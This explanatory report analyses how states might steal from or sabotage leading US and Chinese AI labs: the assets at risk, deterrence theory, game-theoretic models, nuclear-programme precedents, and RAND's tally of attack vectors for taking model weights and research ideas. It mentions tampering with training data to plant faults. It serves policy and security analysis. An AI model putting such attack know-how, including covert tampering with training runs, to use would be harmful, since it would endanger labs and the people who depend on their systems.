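# Sabotage of a leading AI lab as a path to escalation between the United States and China

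## What a leading AI lab has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Only a few exist, most of them in the United States, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Analysts have begun to ask what happens if the country that is behind gives up on catching up by research alone. It could steal the leader's models or ideas, recruit someone inside the company, tamper with a model during training, or disable the data centres with malicious code or bombs. The victim's government would then have to work out who did it and decide how to respond, perhaps within days and perhaps against a nuclear-armed state. Either country could be the attacker or the victim, and American analysts write about disrupting Chinese AI projects as well as defending their own.

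A technology company is worth that kind of confrontation because it hopes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental work, or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. Both terms are loosely defined. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the company Gladstone AI, reserves superintelligence for systems significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. This vagueness could matter in a crisis. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, so a government might act against a breakthrough that has not happened, or miss one that has.

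### The assets

The list of what a lab could lose is short, but the losses are of quite different kinds.

- Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. After a theft the lab still has its own copy. What it has lost is exclusivity: the thief skips the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, and may get a system the lab has not even released. The prize ages quickly, because the lab's next model supersedes it.

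- Algorithmic insights are the research ideas and methods that let a lab train a better model with the same computing power. These age more slowly, since a rival can apply them to its own next model and to the one after that. They are also harder to lock away, because much of the knowledge sits in people's heads.

- Training data and code have become more valuable as the work has shifted. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from bulk text. Its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. Bulk text comes from an internet that Chinese and American labs largely share. The specialised material for post-training does not, so copying it would save a rival real work, and altering it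 could plant a fault in the lab's own next model.

- Staff run the training, hold the access and carry the insights out of the door when they leave. A competitive lab does not need very many of them. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, on Qian's figures, and at that size a few departures could hurt.

- Chips do the computing. A lab that loses access to them can neither train new models nor serve its customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, adds a complication: most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so much of this asset is in somebody else's care. Replacements are slow to come by as well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

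- Data centres house the chips, supply the cooling and link thousands of processors into one machine. Harris and Harris put the lead times for essential infrastructure in years. A lab with spare capacity elsewhere could move its work, at the expense of whatever was running there. A lab without it would simply wait.

- Electric power is the asset a lab can lose without losing anything else. The chips survive an outage and the work resumes when the current does. Chinese labs have less to fear on this score than on chips, since China generates roughly twice as much electricity as the United States and, as Qian argues, advanced chips and memory are what it lacks.

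### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers sort such losses using the security triad. Confidentiality means only the right people can read something, integrity means nobody has altered it without the owner's knowledge, and availability means it works when the owner needs it.

Stealing code, research ideas or weights breaches confidentiality. Tampering with a model during training breaches integrity, and disabling or destroying a data centre breaches availability. Recruiting an insider (an employee, contractor or other person with trusted access who uses it for an attacker) is a means of access that could lead to any of these breaches, because the insider could copy the weights, corrupt the training data or switch off the machines. Most insider cases that people worry about are thefts.

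Sabotage here means deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, so it covers breaches of integrity and availability but not theft alone. The distinction matters because the three kinds of breach look very different to the victim. A lab can have its weights stolen without noticing, since it still has its own copy. Tampering works only until the lab notices it. A data centre outage is obvious within minutes, although its cause may not be.

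An attacker could combine theft and sabotage. Harris and Harris, drawing on interviews with national-security professionals, describe a sequence they call "a very real possibility". In their scenario, the Chinese state notices that an American lab is close to superintelligence and copies what it needs to reproduce the work at home. It then begins to sabotage the lab in some deniable way while Chinese companies complete the work. This is the judgement of unnamed interviewees, and no public case has followed that sequence. But it shows why a lab that discovered a theft could not assume the attack was over.

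The three goals also conflict. A lab that keeps copies of its weights at several sites can survive the loss of one, but thieves then have more places to steal them from.

### Who the attacker might be

"Rogue actor" can refer to several kinds of attacker. A state intelligence or military service acts on orders. A proxy, such as a hacking group or a front company, works for a state in a way the state can deny. A faction inside a government or an army might act without orders, or go well beyond them. Criminal groups steal to sell or extort. A lone insider may act out of a grievance, for a cause or to sell to a buyer.

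Most analysts have a state or its proxy in mind as the attacker, partly because a sustained operation against a well-defended company takes money and trained people. Motive probably matters more. A criminal group can sell stolen weights or demand a ransom, but it cannot train the next model without a very large number of chips, and it gains nothing from merely delaying the lab. A state that is behind in AI gains from the leader's delay even if it steals nothing.

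Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that states can hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage only if labs' security is strong enough to stop non-state actors from getting the models, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere. They leave open whether real labs' security will fall in that range. It is a strange target, and a lab that fell short of it would be open to everyone on the list above.

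How a victim can respond depends on who attacked. Police and courts can deal with a criminal or a lone insider who is within their reach. Against a state, the options include expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions, retaliating in kind and using force, and each invites a response. Threats also work only on someone who could have prevented the attack. An unauthorised faction is therefore a difficult case, because its government can truthfully deny ordering the attack and still be punished for it. A government that used a proxy will falsely make the same denial, and the victim may be unable to tell the two apart.

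### How far ahead, and with how much computing power

How tempting any of this is depends on the size of the American lead, and published measures of that lead disagree. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index and measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present score. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 (data through December 2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Chinese models can also lag in specific skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed significantly below the newest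 frontier systems.

Other measures point to near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a 5 October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap had shrunk to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year.

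Much of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On a different index, which Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* quoted later in 2026, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. A percentage gap on one test is a poor guide to how long the follower needs to catch up, so estimates in months are more useful here. Tom's Hardware reported a lag of six to seven months for a recent pairing and thought it might reach nine as Washington closed off access to rented chips and American labs defended themselves against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, which copies part of its ability without access to its weights). Other evidence suggests a smaller gap.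 Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and a Chinese model leads the open-weight field.

The American lead over China seems to be about half a year, give or take a few months. This estimate covers only models that the public can use, not those either side keeps unreleased. One successful theft could erase a lead that short, and delaying the leader's work by about six months would have much the same effect. Perceptions of the lead add to the pressure. Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer.

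The gap is much wider in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports estimates from October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The Chinese total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

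Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though each runs many sites. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but few of them could host a frontier training run, which takes many thousands of advanced chips. China has less compute to distribute across sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a prominent Huawei AI data centre had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is American. Barnett and Scher think that AI projects' dependence on large clusters makes them fairly easy to watch and sabotage at present, but warn that this could change.

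### How the scenario entered policy debate

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. As Harris and Harris summarise it, he argued that superintelligence might well arrive before the end of the decade, with AI systems taking over most or all AI research. Before then, he argued, a shocking demonstration, an attack or an accident might get the attention of the national-security agencies, and the government would then consider anything from locking down the labs to nationalising them. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

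Until then, people worried mostly about American labs as victims. The theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), introduced in March 2025, applied to both sides. It holds that rival states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Harris and Harris published their Gladstone AI report in April, after a year's work and more than 100 interviews. They called for much tighter defences around American labs and for a national project that would disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. A month later, Barnett and Scher made "Threat of Sabotage" one of their four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI, and rated its risk of war as high.

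More established institutions then took up the subject. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) gathered papers that Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, and the think tank RAND had commissioned from experts in AI and security. In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The evidence there was mixed. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told members that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI. CNAS took a more hedged view in August, saying that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

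The CNAS report assumes AGI for the sake of argument and doubts that it would automatically bring dominance. Even so, it advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels with Beijing on the same subject.

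## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

Attacking another great power's leading AI lab would be very risky, so anyone who expects it has to explain what the attacker would hope to gain. The best-known explanation is that the attacker would be trying to survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, makes this argument. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

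### The argument from survival

A government that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the rival to keep control of the system or lose it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival that keeps control could gain a monopoly on power that leaves every other country at its mercy. If the rival loses control, the system threatens everyone, including the rival. The government therefore has a reason to act even if it does not know whether the rival's safety research is any good.

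Hendrycks and colleagues think a large AI project is easier to damage than to defend. An attacker can choose among many methods, from covertly degrading a training run to wrecking a data centre, and the defender has to guard against all of them. They therefore expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. A state could have good reason to sabotage a rival's project even if threatening to do so deterred nobody.

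Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI gives a state with its own AI project less reason to attack than it gives a state without one. Sabotage delays the rival, but if the attacker uses the delay to build the same technology, it creates the same danger in its own labs. The fear is a good reason to attack if the government would also stop its own project, or if it trusts its own engineers much more than the rival's.

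In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against attacks meant to stop a project outright. It would take much less to delay a project by a few months, which is roughly the size of the American lead.

### A deal that neither side could trust

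War harms both sides, so in principle there is some settlement that each would prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two governments can agree on terms that suit today's balance of power, but if one of them is about to become much stronger, nothing will hold it to those terms later. The weakening side knows this, so it may fight now, while it still has a decent chance, rather than accept a promise that the other side will soon be able to break without consequences.

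Applied to AI, the promise would be something like an American pledge never to use superintelligence to bring down the Chinese government. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses ways to make such a pledge binding. The United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to obstruct work on any successor that lacked the same rule. Delaney suspects the United States would not want to bind itself so tightly.

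The rising state could also compensate its rival in advance by handing over something valuable while the two sides are still roughly equal. That can work when power shifts slowly, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. It fails when the shift is so large and sudden that nothing the rising state could offer now would make up for what its rival expects to lose. An attack meant to forestall such a shift is called preventive, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that seems imminent.

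The decision to attack comes down to a comparison. Let r be the amount by which an attack would reduce the probability of disaster, L the loss if disaster comes, k the direct cost of attacking, w the probability that the attack starts a war, and W the loss from that war. Attacking makes sense when

r × L > k + w × W.

A state has reason to attack a rival's AI project if it expects the attack to prevent more loss to itself than it would cause. People often compare the entire expected loss from waiting with the loss from attacking. That comparison assumes the attack would remove the danger completely, but most attacks would only reduce it.

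The figures in the table below are illustrative. Losing national independence to a rival's superintelligence counts as a loss of 100. An open strike halves the chance of that outcome, but brings a direct loss of 5 and a 10% risk of war. Covert sabotage cuts the chance by a fifth, with a direct loss of 1 and a 2% risk of war. War counts as a loss of 40 for the attacker if the target has no nuclear weapons and 200 if it does.

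| Attack and target | Chance of disaster if the state waits | Loss the attack averts | Cost of attacking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike, no nuclear weapons | 20% | 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Barely |
| Open strike, nuclear-armed | 20% | 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 | No |
| Covert sabotage, nuclear-armed | 20% | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | No |
| Covert sabotage, nuclear-armed | 60% | 12 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Yes |
| Open strike, nuclear-armed | 60% | 30 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Yes |

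A leader who puts the danger at 20% does nothing against a nuclear-armed rival. At 60%, the same leader could justify either kind of attack, though covert sabotage has the larger net gain (7 against 5). Both sides' weapons and data centres are the same in the two rows, so the change in decision comes from the leader's estimate of the danger from a technology that does not exist yet.

### What leaders would have to believe

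RAND researchers have examined those beliefs more closely than anyone else. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging when the race might tempt a state into preventive war. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes at some length. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and writes the newsletter himself.) The framework has four variables:

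- The expected shift in power. A large, fast and lasting shift creates the most pressure.
- How well the available forms of attack would work. Scattered, hardened data centres with spare capacity would make an attack less effective and more expensive.
- What those attacks would cost, retaliation included.
- Whether leaders already think a clash is inevitable. This covers war, and also the expectation that the rival will make extortionate demands once it is stronger. A government that expects to fight anyway does not see war as an extra cost of attacking, so the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks.

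Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. The risk is lower if armies and businesses take years to put AI to use, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

Leaders would also need to believe that force can prevent the shift without setting off a general war, which might bring about the ruin they were trying to avoid. They would have to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

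Burdette and Demelash also think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most accounts of MAIM instead have the laggard attacking the leader before it reaches AGI. One plausible reason for the difference is that a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do, and may have better tools for an attack. A laggard would have to act earlier, on a guess. Because the United States is ahead, this makes an American attack on a Chinese project at least as important to consider as a Chinese attack on an American one. CNAS's advice that Washington rehearse such an intervention is consistent with this view.

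Clark points out that advisers who explain to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to attack, but that keeping leaders ignorant is hard to defend. Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, likewise argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess how far along the other is, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since a race could be fast without being open.

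### Sabotage as a game

Game theory offers another way to test the motive, by working out what each side would do if it cared only about its own results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a choice about speed. Each of two identical countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, its benefit from adopting the technology later.

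A country that accelerates AGI development improves its odds of being first. If the odds rise by d, the country gains d × (A − B), where A − B is the advantage of being first, but it must weigh this against the extra risk of a hasty AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that both sides tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their model does not include sabotage, but the same reasoning extends to it, because slowing a rival also improves a country's odds of being first.

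*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, models sabotage directly as a game between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the best choice for itself and both end up worse off. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

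| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each. Root finds that mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing course alone.

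Repeated play often sustains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish a betrayal in later rounds. With the payoffs above, if one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, the saboteur gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a state that keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. Cooperation then holds only if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round. Root finds, however, that repetition makes the AGI race less stable. The threat of later punishment deters sabotage only if states care about later rounds, and a state that expects AGI to settle the contest soon has little reason to.

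Root also considers "wonder weapons", decisive new arms that an AGI breakthrough might produce. These make it more tempting to get ahead and more dangerous to fall behind. If such a weapon raised the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 10, the chance of another round would have to be at least 87.5% for cooperation to hold. According to Root, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes cooperation even harder to sustain. If striking first could cripple the other side's ability to respond, waiting becomes risky, and each government knows that the other can see this too.

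Shared catastrophic risk is the only factor that favors cooperation. Root means misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what its makers intended. Suppose those risks lower each side's payoff by 2 points in every outcome except mutual cooperation. Sabotaging a cooperative rival would then yield 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage remains one as well, because a state that cooperates while the other sabotages gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by sabotaging too. The two governments could therefore sustain cooperation, but only if each trusted the other.

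The weight this result deserves depends on whether the payoffs are right. A prisoner's dilemma assumes that a state gains more by attacking a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it. If an unprovoked attack carried even a small chance of nuclear war, its payoff could easily be below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation would then be an equilibrium even in the single-round game, although mutual sabotage would remain one too. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the models are best read as accounts of what would follow if leaders valued the outcomes as the models assume.

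### One analyst's odds

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims, with China as the attacker, and estimates the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true.

By one estimate, there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its great-power status, or expect the Communist Party to lose power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. China is good at espionage and would probably have months or years to notice what was happening. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, and it is easier to find out what a lab is doing than to predict how its technology will affect the balance of power.

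He thinks there is about a 60% chance that China would then attack and set American AI development back by at least six months. China's leaders would care about sovereignty above almost everything else and would have little reason to trust American restraint. But they would also fear retaliation, and they might think they could stay close behind without attacking. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because American companies could keep adding computing power gradually, with no single step alarming enough to provoke a response.

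The last claim, also given a probability of about 60%, is that the United States would back down. Delaney reasons that most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that Beijing might accept limits on its own AI work in return. But hawks in Washington could see retreat as weakness, or the labs could continue their work at better-protected sites.

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI down in the way its proponents expect. Two other figures matter more for the danger of a wider conflict. His numbers imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China mounts a successful attack, and about a 17% chance (0.42 × 0.4) that it does so and the United States does not back down. Attacks that fail or cause shorter delays would add to the danger.

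These are one person's judgements. Lowering each by ten points would reduce the 25% to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%. Delaney's estimate need not contradict Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely, because it counts cyberattacks as well as missile strikes, and a state could carry out a damaging cyberattack without starting a war.

### What happened with nuclear programmes

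Governments have faced a similar decision before, over nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some of that history themselves.

The attacks on Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War are the least useful comparison, because the attackers were already at war with Germany and ran no risk of starting one. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the heavy-water equipment at the Vemork plant in February 1943, but production restarted within months. American bombers hit the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. The nearest equivalent today would be an attack on AI data centres after fighting had broken out over Taiwan, which Delaney thinks would seem much less outlandish than one in peacetime.

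Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without being in a full-scale war with either country. Its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, found that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein's government into a more determined and secret effort to build a bomb. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria, which it did not officially acknowledge for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, did not retaliate and did not rebuild. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Syria's leaders not to retaliate, since they had no public boast to answer.

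Iran's nuclear program has faced both covert and open attacks. Stuxnet, malicious code that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium, and no war followed. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

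States have attacked programmes they feared, and the targets often retaliated less than one might expect. But the attacks mostly just delayed the programmes, and Iraq may have worked harder on its programme afterwards. An AI lab could recover faster than Iraq did, because the knowledge would survive and its owners would have far more money.

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided not to. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about acting against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of a strike. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

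China had no nuclear weapons at the time, so nuclear deterrence cannot explain Washington's restraint. Washington held back because it expected a smaller shift in power than the most worried officials did, which is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's framework. Leaders who expected superintelligence to bring total dominance would have more reason to attack.

States do not always attack to keep a monopoly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some people wanted it to use that advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war. Washington did not attack. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was strong in Europe, and American intelligence expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did. The case is weaker evidence of how a state would act if it knew exactly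 when its lead would end.

### When the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons

None of the countries in these cases had nuclear weapons when others attacked its programme or considered doing so, whereas China and the United States both have them now. The closest precedent is from 1969, after border fighting had broken out between the Soviet Union and China, which by then had a small nuclear arsenal. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never carried out the strike, and China's few weapons and American disapproval may each have been a reason.

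Nuclear weapons make an open attack more dangerous, as in the illustrative table, but they also reduce the need for one. Fearon, whose work on commitment problems explains why a state might strike early, doubts that AI creates this danger. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or a perfect defence against those that survived. Such a strike would be extremely complex, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver the warheads. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

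If Fearon is right, the lagging state's survival is not at stake, and the first half of the MAIM argument is much weaker. A rival with superintelligence could still outgrow that state, outbid it for allies and coerce it in many ways. These would be serious losses, but they are poor reasons to risk nuclear war.

His argument can reassure only a government that accepts it. Mueller notes that leaders who fear that a rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if no such strike is technically possible. Brundage makes a similar point about a state that thinks its deterrent is about to stop working. Nuclear weapons also make covert attacks more attractive than open ones. A government that would never bomb an American or Chinese data centre might still tamper with a training run if it thought the chance of discovery was low enough.

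### Whether there is a prize, and whether China wants it

Some critics doubt that building AGI first would bring dominance. CNAS argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence by finding valuable tasks that the system does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. It identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and the political effects that follow. The last two could easily hurt the country that built AGI first. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the two countries, including races to adopt AI in the economy and in national security. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the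 race for AGI and is in a much weaker position in the others.

A lead in AI may not last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader achieves, much as the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to end that monopoly, and four years could be a very long time in AI. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also considers it unlikely that either country will gain a lead big enough for hegemony, since that would require a breakthrough the leader could defend. AI that rapidly improved itself might be such a breakthrough, so much of this dispute is about how fast AI will develop once it does most of the research.

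China's aims are less clear. CNAS considers four ways to interpret China's approach and finds that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), the published version of Chan's testimony to Congress, describes a "full-stack" effort running from chips to applications, with AI as a general-purpose technology. American Affairs reports that this view of AI, which treats it rather like electricity, is perhaps the most influential one in China. Another Chinese school of thought, which appears in high-level planning documents, holds that making language models larger will not lead to AGI and that robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world are a better route.

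Official targets fit this account. The August 2025 "AI Plus" plan from China's cabinet, the State Council, calls for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without building AGI. The Wire China goes further and calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI a powerful but misleading narrative.

Not all Chinese companies share the government's priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as playing a different game from their American rivals, but also as rushing to build world-class models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. His audience included customers and investors, so this is weak evidence about what Beijing wants, but an American official looking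 for signs of a race would easily find them.

A state might attack because of what it believes about a rival's aims, whether or not the belief is correct. An article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based publication, treats a series of American policies, including orders from both of Donald Trump's terms, as a strategy for leadership in artificial general intelligence (AGI), although the titles of those orders mention only AI. Chinese leaders who were not seeking AGI themselves might still attack if they became convinced that the United States was about to achieve it. If the United States wrongly believed that China was racing to build AGI, it could decide to strike first to protect its lead.

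Theft fits the current evidence on China's aims better than sabotage does. A government that mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy gains much more from copying the leader's work than from destroying it. Its calculation would change if it came to believe it could no longer keep up.

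## Stealing code, research ideas and model weights

A government that would rather copy a leading lab's work than sabotage it can steal the model weights, obtain the algorithmic insights behind them, or distil the model by using it as a customer would.

Stealing a model's weights means breaking into well-protected machines and moving a very large file out of them. The thief can then run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Training budgets have grown a great deal since, so a thief would now save much more. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or basic structure, but RAND thinks it might be possible to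 infer that from the weights.

A thief that steals algorithmic insights must still train a model of its own to use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made all its later models far more usable, but it would have needed chips, data and good engineers to do so. Stolen code is useful in a similar way, and also saves the thief's engineers from working out the details themselves.

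Distillation doesn't require a break-in, but it does require asking the model a huge number of questions. The copier gains ability mostly in the areas it asked about, and it can copy only models that the lab lets customers use.

American thieves would have less reason to steal Chinese model weights, because Chinese companies release many of them publicly. Unreleased models and unpublished methods would still be worth stealing.

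### The ways in

RAND interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff from frontier labs, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. Most of these vectors have real-world precedents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for algorithmic insights with 20 experts and found 44 vectors. Both lists use the same nine categories.

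| Category | What it covers | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that let an outsider's software run on the lab's machines | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Use of a real employee's login | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | Faults in the system that decides who gets in | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access control | Careless settings or forgotten copies that leave a way round | 3 | 2 |
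| AI-specific | Weaknesses in machine-learning software, or copying through a model's answers | 5 | 5 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, surveillance and reaching isolated machines | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | Anything from a stolen device to a military takeover | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | Attacks through the lab's suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, among others | 5 | 7 |
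| **Total** | | **38** | **44** |

The first four categories, which cover conventional hacking, shrink from 15 vectors to 10 when the target is an idea, while surveillance, physical access and human intelligence together grow from 15 to 25. Some of this difference comes from how the two teams divided their lists, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count only six vectors as new. But the shift makes sense, because a spy can overhear an idea or photograph it on a screen and can't steal a terabyte of data that way.

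An attack vector is usually one step in a longer operation that combines several. RAND's main conclusion is that strong protection against one category of vector does little against the others. A lab with excellent software security could still lose its weights through a careless supplier.

### Five sizes of attacker

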